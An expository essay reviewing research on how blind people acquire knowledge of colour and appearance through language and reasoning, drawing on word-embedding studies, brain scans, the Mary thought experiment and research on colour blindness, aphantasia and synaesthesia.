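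van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, reanalysed these ratings. On average the two groups gave remarkably similar answers. Both thought of red as hot and aggressive, blue as cold and white as clean. To see how far people agreed within each group, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from what people were rating and not from who was rating it. It would be 1 if everyone gave identical ratings and about 0 if their ratings had nothing in common. It was 0.49 for the sighted group and 0.35 for the blind group.

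The blind participants therefore disagreed with one another more, and van Paridon and Lupyan's earlier paper with Liu showed that this wasn't just because there were fewer of them. Some blind participants gave ratings very close to those of sighted people, while others did not. But when van Paridon and colleagues gave the same scales to 100 sighted American students, agreement was only 0.27, lower than among the blind New Zealanders. The students did the task online, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the gap between 0.35 and 0.49 is no larger than the gap between two groups of sighted people, so we can't treat it as a measure of what sight adds.

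Blind people can also share sighted people's colour associations but hold them more weakly. For example, sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age did too, but to a lesser extent.

### How "blue" comes to be cold

If blind people learned these associations from language, language must contain them. Van Paridon and Lupyan looked for them in word embeddings. They trained a fairly simple model on a large collection of American fiction to predict which words occur near which others, so words that appear in similar contexts ended up with similar embeddings.

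To find out how cold "blue" is, they subtracted the embedding of "cold" from the embedding of "hot". The result is an arrow that points from cold to hot. They then measured how closely the direction of "blue" agrees with that arrow, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(hot − cold, blue) = (hot − cold) · blue / (|hot − cold| × |blue|)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results, and the vertical bars mean length. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

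Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings had two numbers, and that "hot" was (5, 1) and "cold" was (1, 4). The arrow from cold to hot is then (4, −3), which has length 5. If "blue" is (5, 12), which has length 13, its cosine with the arrow is (20 − 36)/65, or about −0.25, so blue is on the cold side. If "red" is (12, 5), which also has length 13, its cosine is (48 − 15)/65, or about 0.51, so red is on the hot side. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

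The researchers did this for every colour and every scale, and used the results to predict people's ratings. They added 130 American students to the sighted group. When a colour's position in the model changed by one standard deviation, ratings changed on average by 0.40 standard deviations among sighted people and 0.33 among blind people. This moderate fit leaves much of what people think about colours unexplained.

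The model did not predict the blind participants better than the sighted ones, even though both it and the blind participants depended on language. But with only 12 blind participants, the estimate for them is imprecise (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and the two groups may not really differ. A different kind of experiment suggests that blind people do rely more on patterns in language. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, participants decided whether something was a real word. When a word had many neighbours of similar meaning, the blind group's responses sped up more than the sighted group's.

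Van Paridon and Lupyan then tried to find out which sentences the model had learned from. It could have learned from sentences that mention a colour and an adjective together, such as "the fire was red hot". It could also have learned from sentences that link the two through a third word. "Ice" occurs near "cold" in some sentences and near "blue" in others, so "blue" and "cold" could become associated even if they never occurred together. To find likely linking words, the researchers asked 100 sighted students for a word that went with each pair, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe. They deleted different sets of sentences from the fiction, trained the model again each time, and checked how well it still predicted the ratings.

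| Sentences deleted | Share of the text | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a colour and an adjective together | 1% | Almost none |
| Those with a close neighbour of any of the colours or adjectives | 80% | Some loss |
| Those with a linking word suggested by at least two students | 31% | Larger loss |

Deleting the linking words did more damage than deleting 80% of the text, so the amount of text deleted can't be the whole explanation, although it isn't surprising that deleting 31% of a text does more damage than deleting 1%. There were only 242 linking words, fewer than one for each pair of a colour and an adjective.

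In a further experiment, the researchers recorded how the embeddings changed after every sentence. Of the thousand sentences that moved "blue" most towards "cold", 447 contained "cold", 326 contained "hot" and 303 contained "blue", but hardly any contained more than one of these words. One of the most effective described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. It doesn't contain "blue", but many other sentences will have mentioned something blue at the seaside. The full study, *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), reached the same conclusion about indirect links, and found that fiction was a better source of these associations than the other kinds of text it tested.

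This shows that direct statements aren't needed, but not that people ignore them. As van Paridon and colleagues noted, the model learns to predict the words that surround a word, and two words don't become similar just by appearing next to each other. But a blind child who hears "red hot" may well learn that red things are hot. Blind people also don't have to learn from novels. Sighted students who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the model's, though they may all have read enough that reading more made no difference.

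### Associations or theories

The same method can't easily explain why someone would think polar bears are black to keep warm. "Polar bear" often appears with "white" and "snow", so a person who only tracked which words go together would be unlikely to come up with black. The blind participants seem to have inferred the colour from what they knew about heat and animals.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues propose that blind people often use intuitive theories, meaning their everyday understanding of what causes what, to learn about appearance from language. One of the researchers, Barbara Landau, had found with Lila Gleitman in the 1980s that a blind four-year-old girl knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it. A person who also knows why people colour things could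 work out a good deal about objects that no one has described to them.

To test this, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs with similar shapes. Having many colours would help one object in each pair serve its purpose, but would be irrelevant or a nuisance in the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

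Both groups gave more colours to objects that benefited from them, and the increase was about the same. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with the mean estimates of 40 sighted participants, compared with 0.72 for the remaining sighted participants. When asked for reasons, a sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Another thought that a manual would have a single colour so that it was easy to find among other booklets. This is a good reason, but most people wouldn't think of it.

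Other sighted people had rated how useful many colours would be for each object. These ratings correlated with the number of colours at 0.84 for the sighted group and 0.82 for the blind group. The theory predicts this, but the raters had seen fairy tale books and may have rated colour as useful for them because they remembered colourful ones. Word associations could also produce the result, since "fairy tale" probably occurs near "bright" and "colourful" more often than "instruction manual" does. People might think of the child's attention only when asked to explain their answer.

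The researchers gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4, which also assigned more colours to the objects that benefited. They conclude that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. GPT-4's estimates did agree less with people's estimates than people agreed with one another, and it gave a strange answer for scrapbooking tape. But on the differences within pairs, the blind participants agreed with GPT-4 (0.60) at least as well as they agreed with sighted people (0.51). It is hard to count that result as evidence that GPT-4 and blind people learned differently. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4 has something like an intuitive theory of its own.

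A sharper test would use objects whose purpose conflicts with the usual associations of their names, such as a children's book that a smuggler made to escape notice. People would guess that the book had many colours if they relied on associations, but few if they reasoned about its purpose. The experiments with invented gems and gadgets come closest to such a test so far, and their results favour the theory.

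Both accounts are probably right, but about different things. First principles give little reason for blue to be cold, so someone who has never seen ice or a winter sky must learn this from how people talk. But a blind person could work out that sweets come in several colours to show their flavours. On both accounts, the knowledge ultimately comes from language, because blind people must have heard about colour before they could reason about it.

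### Where the brain keeps this knowledge

Locke's story suggests that blind people may also understand colour by privately turning it into something they can sense. If one blind person thinks of scarlet as a trumpet and another as a hot pepper, both might say sensible things about scarlet without having learned them from patterns in language alone. Ostarek and Bottini take this idea seriously but argue that brain scans count against it.

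In *Different neural networks for conceptual retrieval in sighted and blind*, Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains while they judged how similar two colours or two actions were. Brain areas tend to respond less when something similar comes up twice in a row, so a weaker response to "red" and "orange" than to "red" and "blue" suggests that an area registers the similarity of colours. This weaker response appeared in the visual cortex in sighted people, but in parts of the temporal lobe involved in language in people who had been blind from an early age. The two groups used largely similar networks when they thought about actions, which blind people can also know through their own movements.

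*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compared how the brains of blind and sighted people represent the colours of familiar objects, such as fruits and vegetables. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe held colour knowledge in both groups, while areas involved in colour vision held it only in the sighted. So sighted people seem to store the redness of a strawberry in two forms, one derived from seeing strawberries and the other from language and reasoning, while blind people have only the second.

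Caramazza describes the region that handles colour in blind people as one that usually deals with words such as "justice" and "virtue", which refer to nothing the senses can detect. The experiment he was discussing, *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018), also found a difference between words like "rainbow" and words like "freedom". It compared words for things that blind people can perceive, such as "rain", with words for things they can't, such as "rainbow" and "red", and with abstract words such as "freedom". In the 12 blind participants, the upper part of the front of the left temporal lobe responded more to "rainbow" than to "rain". A neighbouring part, further to the side, responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow" in both blind and sighted participants. So the brains of blind people appear to represent a rainbow as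 something that exists in the world but that they can't perceive.

These results fit the idea that blind people's colour knowledge comes from language and reasoning, but they don't entirely rule out that some blind people link colours to other sensations, as Locke's blind man likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. The scans average over many people, so if each person linked scarlet to a different sound or taste, the links might not show up. Different locations in the brain also don't imply different meanings, because two brain areas can contain the same similarity structure.

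The two forms may also depend on each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, studied 33 stroke patients. Those with more damage to the fibres connecting the visual cortex with the language region near the front of the temporal lobe had a weaker trace of objects' colours in the visual cortex. They also did worse on tests of what colour things are, even tests without words. But language can't be essential for every brain, because Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that monkeys also know the colours of objects.

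### Mary

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. There she has learned everything science could ever discover about colour, light, eyes and brains, including exactly what happens in people's heads when they look at a ripe tomato. Jackson asked whether she learns anything when she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself.

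Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something new, namely what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts. So, he argued, there are facts that aren't physical, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

Some physicalists deny that Mary would learn anything. Daniel Dennett imagined her captors trying to trick her by showing her a blue banana first. He thought she would spot the trick at once, because someone who knew everything physical would know how blue and yellow things would each affect her. Most physicalists find this hard to accept, and say instead that Mary learns something, but not a new fact.

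David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. Reading can't give her that ability, any more than it can teach someone to ride a bicycle. An objection is that people can see many more shades than they can remember. Someone looking at an exact shade of red knows what it is like to see it, even if they couldn't imagine it a minute later or tell it apart from similar shades. If so, knowing what it is like to see a colour can't be just the ability to imagine and recognise it.

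Others argue that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the bag only when he could think of that person as "I". Similarly, Mary may have known everything about the brain state that people are in when they see red, and then come to think about that state by being in it. David Chalmers objects that physicalists must then explain, in physical terms, why being in a state gives us this special way of thinking about it, and he doesn't think they can. Jackson eventually accepted physicalism, though many philosophers still find his original argument convincing.

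Whoever is right, Mary would have answered every question in the experiments on blind people correctly, including the one about bananas. If there is something she doesn't know, those experiments couldn't detect the same gap in a blind person's knowledge. Her ignorance would also have nothing to do with reference, because when she says in her room that tomatoes are red, she is talking about the same colour as everyone else.

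If the reply about guises is right, blind and sighted people have different concepts in a fairly clear sense. They share one concept of red, which they use when they explain that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them. Sighted people also have a second concept of the same colour, which they can get only by seeing it. On the ability view, sighted people have the same concept as blind people but can do more with it.

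Unlike people who have been totally blind from birth, Mary knows what it is like for one thing to look lighter than another, because she has seen black, white and grey. Martine Nida-Rümelin's version of the story is closer to Molyneux's question. Her scientist, Marianna, first goes from the black-and-white room to a house with coloured walls but no tomatoes, grass or anything else whose colour she could look up. There she learns what it is like to see each colour, but not which one is called red.

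Marianna might be able to work out which colour name goes with which experience. She knows from her books that the colours aren't evenly arranged, and that vivid yellow, for example, is lighter than vivid blue. With enough colours in front of her, she could pair them with their names from such irregularities alone, as in unsupervised matching, even though she hadn't learned beforehand from the arrangement of colours what any of the experiences would be like.

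Cheselden's patient is the closest real case, though only a loose match. Before his operation the boy could make out black, white and scarlet in a strong light. When he saw these colours clearly afterwards, he didn't recognise them, though he thought scarlet the most beautiful of all the colours.

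## Trees and animals known by touch and talk

People can know scarlet firsthand only by seeing it, but they can also know a tree by touching it, smelling it, climbing it and hearing the wind in it. Someone born blind can therefore learn much of what "tree" means without relying on what sighted people say.

A woman blind from birth who grew up beside a wood could have learned about trees by running her hands over bark, listening to leaves, climbing until the branches got thin, and asking questions. She would know that trees have roots, trunks and leaves, that they grow slowly from seeds, that people make tables out of them, and that oaks and pines are two kinds. Her sighted neighbour would know the same things and would also have learned some of them from other people, since roots are mostly underground and few people watch an acorn become an oak.

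The most obvious thing she lacks is the tree's outline. Her neighbour can see a whole tree at a glance from half a mile away, while she has to piece together its shape from the branches she can reach and what people tell her. A model small enough to hold would help, just as a globe helps sighted people with the shape of the continents. She knows only from other people that maple leaves turn red in autumn, but she can tell the season is changing when she feels the leaves go brittle and hears them underfoot. The feel of bark and the coolness of shade probably matter more in her idea of a tree than in her neighbour's, though he can feel them too.

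### Putnam's elms and beeches

These differences need not stop the two of them from talking about the same things. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet by "elm" he meant elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. If the concept in a speaker's head determined what a word referred to, his "elm" and "beech" would have referred to the same trees.

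Putnam's explanation was that speakers divide the work of language. Some people can tell elms from beeches, and everyone else relies on them, much as people buy gold rings without knowing how to test for gold. Contact with the things themselves matters too. When people point to some water and call it "water", they mean the word to cover anything that is the same liquid. So the word could refer to the same liquid in 1750 as in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew its chemical make-up.

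*Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* objects that if contact with samples fixes what a word refers to, experts aren't needed to fix it. Someone who takes "elm" to mean anything with the same underlying structure as typical elms has already fixed the word's reference, and needs experts only to say which other trees qualify. That seems right for a person who has come across an elm and knows it was one. But Putnam, who couldn't have picked out an elm, still seems to need other people to connect his word with elms rather than beeches.

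The blind woman can refer to elms on either account. She can put her hand on one and mean "this kind of tree", or she can rely on botanists, as Putnam did. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but she might learn to do so by touch, since an old elm has deeply ridged bark and a beech has smooth bark.

Unlike elms, trees are not a single branch of the plant kingdom. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry than to an oak. Botanists can't discover a hidden structure that all trees share and other plants lack, so the meaning of "tree" depends more on the features ordinary speakers use to recognize trees, such as height, wood and a trunk. But a blind person can find out about all of these by touching and climbing trees.

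Putnam's argument shows that the woman and her neighbour could refer to the same trees even if their concepts of a tree were very different. It doesn't show that they have the same concept. How different their concepts are is a question for psychologists, who have mostly studied people's concepts of animals. Animals are a harder test than trees because few people, blind or sighted, have ever touched animals such as hippopotamuses.

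### Sorting thirty animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 more sighted adults who took part online. Participants who came in person got the animals' names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ranked animals by size and by height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

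On average, the groups put the animals in almost the same order of size. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted ones. But individual blind participants' agreement with the online group averaged 50%, compared with 81% for sighted participants. They tended to agree on large differences but not on finer ones. Both groups ranked elephants above cows, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

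For the sorting tasks, the researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. This gave them a similarity structure for each group, and they could then correlate the two. They also used the labels that sighted participants gave their piles to measure how easy each property is to put into words. The score is roughly the chance that two labels for the same animal would match.

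| Sorted by | Correlation between the two groups | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

When sorting animals by colour, sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans, because all three are white, and pigs with flamingos. Blind participants did not form these groups. They showed a weak tendency (a correlation of 0.21) to put closely related animals together, which the sighted participants did not. The blind participants seem to have guessed that animals of the same kind look alike.

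Blind participants also reasoned from what they knew about groups of animals in other tasks. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so in this case reasoning from knowledge of fish worked better than remembering what a shark looks like.

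The blind and sighted groups also differed when they sorted animals by diet, which isn't a matter of appearance, although they agreed about where animals live. The blind participants also rated the animals as less familiar. Perhaps they knew less about animals in general, which would explain some of the disagreement about appearance.

### Could sighted people's talk have taught the colours?

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest property to describe. If they learned what animals look like mainly by remembering sighted people's descriptions, we would expect them to do best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from an animal's kind and way of life. Someone who hears that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

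Two groups of researchers objected. Ostarek and colleagues think that sighted people seldom mention typical colours. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles and found that for 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. Only a quarter of all the colours mentioned were typical. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". People who learned from descriptions like these would get many colours wrong, so the blind participants' errors don't show that they learned in some other way.

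Kim and colleagues replied, in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019), that many of these mentions come from phrases like "black sheep" and names like the Pink Panther. The blind participants had not simply absorbed these pairings, because they still named an animal's typical colour more often than any other. A person who hears that a crow is white will usually realise that the speaker mentioned it because most crows aren't. This reply is a good argument against the idea that blind people only track which words occur together. But it is compatible with learning from descriptions, if people remember being told once that elephants are grey and know not to take "white elephant" literally.

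For *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, Campbell, Righter and colleagues recorded what 15 blind and 15 sighted children under three heard at home. The two groups heard largely similar language, even for highly visual words.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan made the other objection in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They used word embeddings from the same kind of simple model that van Paridon and Lupyan trained on fiction. Similarities between the embeddings of the 30 animals correlated with how both blind and sighted people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, and with how closely the animals are related. The correlations were fairly weak, but the model had no separate machinery for reasoning about birds and feathers. Lewis and colleagues concluded that patterns in language contain a good deal of information about appearance,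 including which animals belong to which kind.

In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim and colleagues replied that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the model. The model also made mistakes no person made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. These results are evidence that people were doing something the model was not. They are weaker evidence about how much can be learned from text, because the model was very crude compared with today's language models.

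The two accounts can be combined here, as they can for the colours of objects. As Ostarek and colleagues said, people must learn that a robin is a bird before they can infer that it has feathers, and they could learn this from patterns in language. An animal's typical colour is hard to learn either way, because people rarely state it and it is hard to predict from anything else.

### Spoons, bread and alligators

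The sorting tasks measure what people know about appearance when asked, not how important appearance is to their idea of a thing. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted Dutch speakers heard 100 nouns and rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each thing through each sense. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 compared with 2.74 for the sighted group. Their ratings were higher for food, musical instruments, fabrics and other things people handle, and even for things known for their smell, but not for animals. The animals included alligators and storks, which few participants will have touched.

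The two groups' average ratings for vision did not differ reliably. The researchers had asked about "people" rather than the participants themselves, because they expected that blind participants would otherwise rate vision at zero. The vision ratings therefore show that blind people know how much others rely on sight, not that sight is equally important in their own concepts. The blind participants' higher touch ratings are more revealing, because they may reflect the participants' own experience of handling things, even though the question was about people in general.

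Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, used a less direct method. They gave 30 Turkish speakers who had been blind from birth or early in life, and 30 sighted ones, six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone. The blind participants gestured for fewer of the animals and large objects, such as bridges, but the two groups did not clearly differ on things people hold. For "spoon", sighted people mimed eating, while blind people shaped their hands into the hollow of a spoon. For "bread", one sighted participant mimed slicing a loaf and one blind participant mimed smelling it.

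Blind people don't see other people's gestures, so some of the differences may come from lack of practice. But this can't explain everything, because the same participants also differed when they listed features of each thing in writing. The blind group mentioned animals' sounds more often, and their colour and size less often. When they did mention colour, they said only that a thing was colourful, whereas sighted people wrote, for example, that lions are yellow.

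The blind participants mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than the sighted did, but drew them in the air less often. The researchers suggest that knowing an object's shape in words may be different from knowing its contours. The woman beside the wood might likewise say correctly that a poplar is tall and narrow, but hesitate if asked to trace one in the air.

### Sparrows in the scanner

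In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues scanned the brains of 21 blind and 22 sighted adults while they judged how similar two words were in meaning. Some pairs named birds, mammals or places, such as "barn" and "garage". Others were verbs for sounds, for actions of the hand and mouth, or for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow".

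The blind and sighted groups' average judgements correlated at 0.60 for birds and 0.68 for mammals, compared with 0.86 for places. For the verbs about light, the correlation was 0.85, about the same as for the other verbs, even though people perceive light only by sight. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that these verbs are easier to learn from language because they differ mainly in how bright the light is and whether it comes and goes. Birds differ in many ways that are hard to describe and seem arbitrary. The participants came mostly from in and around Baltimore, and the average city-dweller may know little about how a sparrow differs from a finch beyond their looks.

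In both blind and sighted people, the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, responded more to animals than to places. A region of the left temporal lobe that responds to verbs did so equally in both groups, including to verbs for light. The researchers found no sign that words for animals or light produced more activity in the early visual areas of sighted people than of blind people. This counts against the idea that sighted people understand "sparkle" by recreating what it looks like. However, sighted people do use areas involved in colour vision when they think about the colours of objects, and Hauptman and colleagues can't fully explain why colour is different.

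They conclude that concepts develop independently of the senses. The evidence supports this for broad categories, but the scans mainly tested whether the brain distinguishes animals from places, whereas the two groups disagreed about which birds are similar. Two people could both use the precuneus to represent animals and still differ in how similarly it represents sparrows and finches. The analysis also distinguished animals from places more accurately in the sighted group, though the distinction was clear in both.

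### Emphasis or concept

If a concept is everything a person associates with a word, with some associations mattering more than others, then blind and sighted people have different concepts of a spoon, but a baker and a customer also have different concepts of bread. Kim and colleagues mention research in which Itzaj Maya people and students in Michigan had different ideas about plants and animals, and the Itzaj Maya people's ideas were richer, although neither group was blind.

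Hauptman and colleagues discuss a theory that divides a concept into a core that everyone shares and a way of recognising examples, which depends on the senses a person has. The theory suits the tree case well, since the blind woman recognises a tree by its bark and her neighbour by its outline. But it is hard to say what belongs to the core. For Putnam, the core of "elm" would have contained so little that it fitted beeches equally well.

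Another test is whether people can correct each other. When one person says that hippos have fur and another says that they have bare skin, they contradict each other, which is possible only if both are talking about hippos. A zookeeper could settle the matter, and both would accept the answer. A blind participant who had sorted the hippo with the furry animals could then move the card. By this test, the studies have found differences in emphasis and detail and some gaps in knowledge, but not concepts so different that people are talking about different things.

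## How much perceptual experience varies from person to person

Sighted people also see differently from one another, often without knowing it. The chemist John Dalton was in his twenties when he noticed that a pink geranium looked sky-blue to him by day and red by candlelight. His brother saw the same change, but his friends did not. According to *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness*, Dalton published the first scientific paper on colour blindness in 1798, after realising that he had it.

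### Missing distinctions and extra ones

Colour vision depends on cells in the retina called cones. Most people have three kinds, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. The brain tells red from green by comparing the medium cones with the long ones. *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies* (Basim, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual gap between the wavelengths these two kinds respond to best as about 25 nanometres. In red-green colour blindness, one of the two kinds is missing, or its best wavelength has shifted towards the other's, leaving a gap of 12 nanometres at most and sometimes only 1.

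The genes for both kinds are on the X chromosome. A man has only one X chromosome, so he has no second copy to compensate for an altered gene. *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency* (Almustanyir, 2025) puts the rate at up to 8% of men and 0.5% of women of Northern European descent, and lower in Asian and African populations. In a Nigerian study cited there, 81% of the colour-blind students did not know they were colour-blind.

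Colour deficiency is mainly a difference in information. *Coloured filters can simulate colour deficiency in normal vision* estimates that people with typical vision can tell apart about 2 million colours, while those who lack one kind of cone can in theory tell apart as few as 140,000. How far their experience differs is harder to say. Basim and colleagues tested 15 people with shifted cones, who needed roughly ten times as much contrast between red and green as other people to notice a change. After two minutes of watching red-green flicker, the ten whose medium cones had shifted became less sensitive by a factor of 1.7. The researchers had predicted a smaller loss, because such a weak signal should dull sensitivity very little if the brain simply passes it on. The brain seems to amplify the signal, so strong reds and greens may look more vivid to these people than their cones would suggest.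 The results for the other five, whose long cones had shifted, were mixed.

Some women have an extra kind of cone. If a woman inherits an ordinary pigment gene on one X chromosome and a shifted one on the other, each cone uses one of the two at random, so her retina contains four kinds of cone. *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) estimates that this is true of 12% of women. Few of them seem to benefit. *Tetrachromacy* (Jordan and Mollon) describes a test in which women saw three lights in a row, two of them pure yellow and one a mixture of red and green. With the right mixture, people with three kinds of cone can't pick the odd one out. One of the 18 women who carried the gene for a shifted medium cone could always do it, but none of the 7 who carried the gene for a shifted long cone could.

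An extra type of cone helps only if its signal differs enough from those of the other cones and the brain can keep it separate. Jordan and Mollon estimate that fewer than 50,000 of 3.9 million carriers in the United Kingdom have the ideal spacing. The woman who passed could see a difference that other people miss, but the test didn't show what it looked like to her. She might see finer shades of familiar yellows and oranges, or a colour that nobody else has seen.

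Some colour-blind men with a shifted medium cone can tell apart colours that look identical to everyone else, because their cones compare different wavelengths. They also miss some distinctions that other people see, so people can't simply be ranked by how many colours they can see, with colour-blind men at the bottom and this woman at the top.

Smell varies in a similar way. Androstenone, a substance found in sweat and pork, smells like urine to some people and sweet to others, and many can't smell it at all. This is partly because of differences in a single gene for a smell receptor. Surveys in Europe have found that about one adult in twenty can hardly smell anything, usually because infection, injury or age has damaged the cells in the nose or their connections to the brain. People who suddenly lose their sense of smell tend to notice, at least when they eat, but the few born without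 it often find out only in later childhood or their teens, having learned from other people to say that flowers smell nice.

Some blind people echolocate. They click their tongues or tap a cane and use the echoes to work out where a wall or a parked car is, and sometimes what shape it is. One rough estimate is that 20 to 30% of totally blind people do this to some extent. Many used to report that they felt obstacles on their faces. In the 1940s, researchers at Cornell University had blind people and blindfolded sighted people walk towards a wall. They still stopped in time with thick felt over their faces, but walked into the wall with their ears plugged. So people can be wrong about which sense they are using. In 2011, brain scans of two blind expert echolocators showed that echoes activated areas that sighted people use for vision. Sighted people can also learn to echolocate with a few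 weeks of practice, so most of them have the necessary hearing but don't use it this way.

### People who can't picture a beach

People with aphantasia can't form mental images at will. They know that a beach has sand and waves, and would recognise one at once, but see nothing when asked to imagine one. They may have the same information as anyone else about how beaches look, but their experience of thinking about beaches is very different.

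In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton found that mental imagery varies between people when he asked them to describe their mental picture of that morning's breakfast table. Many of the scientists he asked said they had no such pictures and had assumed that people who described them were speaking figuratively. Galton compared these scientists to colour-blind people who did not yet know they were colour-blind. According to *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye*, researchers then largely ignored the subject for over a century.

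*An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* combined questionnaires from 9,063 people and estimated that 0.9% have aphantasia, meaning they have no mental images, and another 3.3% have only faint ones. A further 6.1% have images about as vivid as seeing. Other estimates of aphantasia go up to 5%, depending partly on how faint an image has to be to count as none. The cause is not known.

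Two experiments count against the idea that people with aphantasia have ordinary images and merely describe them differently. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* describes one in which a person looks at red stripes with one eye and blue stripes with the other, and sees only one set at a time. Imagining red stripes beforehand makes most people more likely to see the red ones, but it has no such effect on people who cannot form an image. *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* reports that most people's pupils respond to the brightness of what they are imagining, while a group with aphantasia showed no such response.

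People with aphantasia don't report difficulty understanding what they hear or read. This is a problem for Hume's copy principle, since they understand "beach" without a mental image of one. But images may affect how people respond to words. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* cites evidence that people with aphantasia react less than others to frightening stories, but just as much to frightening pictures.

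In synaesthesia, one kind of stimulus regularly causes an experience of another kind, such as a colour for each letter or sound. In 2006, Julia Simner and colleagues found some form of it in about 4% of people, and it runs in families. Many people with synaesthesia assume that everyone's letters are coloured until they happen to hear otherwise. One theory is that neighbouring brain areas have extra connections, and another is that everyone has the connections but most brains suppress them. Researchers test for synaesthesia by asking people for the colour of each letter, then repeating the test months later without warning. People with synaesthesia give nearly the same answers both times, while others forget what they said. A person who sees a red A learns nothing more about the letter than anyone else does, so the difference is in experience, though it may affect which letters seem alike.

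### Sad greys and joyful yellows

Colour-blind people have seen some colours and heard the same talk about them as everyone else, so they can help show how much colour associations depend on sight. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) recruited 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men in Switzerland. About half of each group read the French names of 12 colours, and the rest saw a typical patch of each colour on a screen. For each colour, the men chose any number of 20 emotions arranged in a wheel, or none.

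The researchers also gave the men three tests of colour vision, one before this task and two after it. For the main comparison, they excluded men with intermediate scores, leaving 49 who were clearly colour-blind and 56 who clearly were not. They calculated the proportion of men in each group who had linked each colour with each emotion, then correlated the two groups' tables of 240 proportions each.

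| Tables compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Colour-blind and other men, colour names | 0.82 |
| Colour-blind and other men, colour patches | 0.80 |
| Names and patches, colour-blind men | 0.74 |
| Names and patches, other men | 0.83 |

At least half the men in both groups linked red with love and with anger, yellow with joy, and brown with disgust. Men with more severe colour blindness were no less likely to link colours with emotions. In the last row of the table, two sets of men with ordinary colour vision, one reading colour names and the other seeing patches, agreed at 0.83, so the colour-blind men could hardly have agreed with them more closely than they did.

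Purple was the exception, with correlations of only 0.07 for the name and 0.09 for the patch. Most of the other men thought of purple as positive, especially when they saw it as a word, and linked it mainly with love, while the colour-blind men linked it with a mixture of good and bad emotions. This could be because purple may look much like blue to someone who sees little red. But people with ordinary vision also disagree about purple, and no single link between purple and an emotion differed reliably between the groups.

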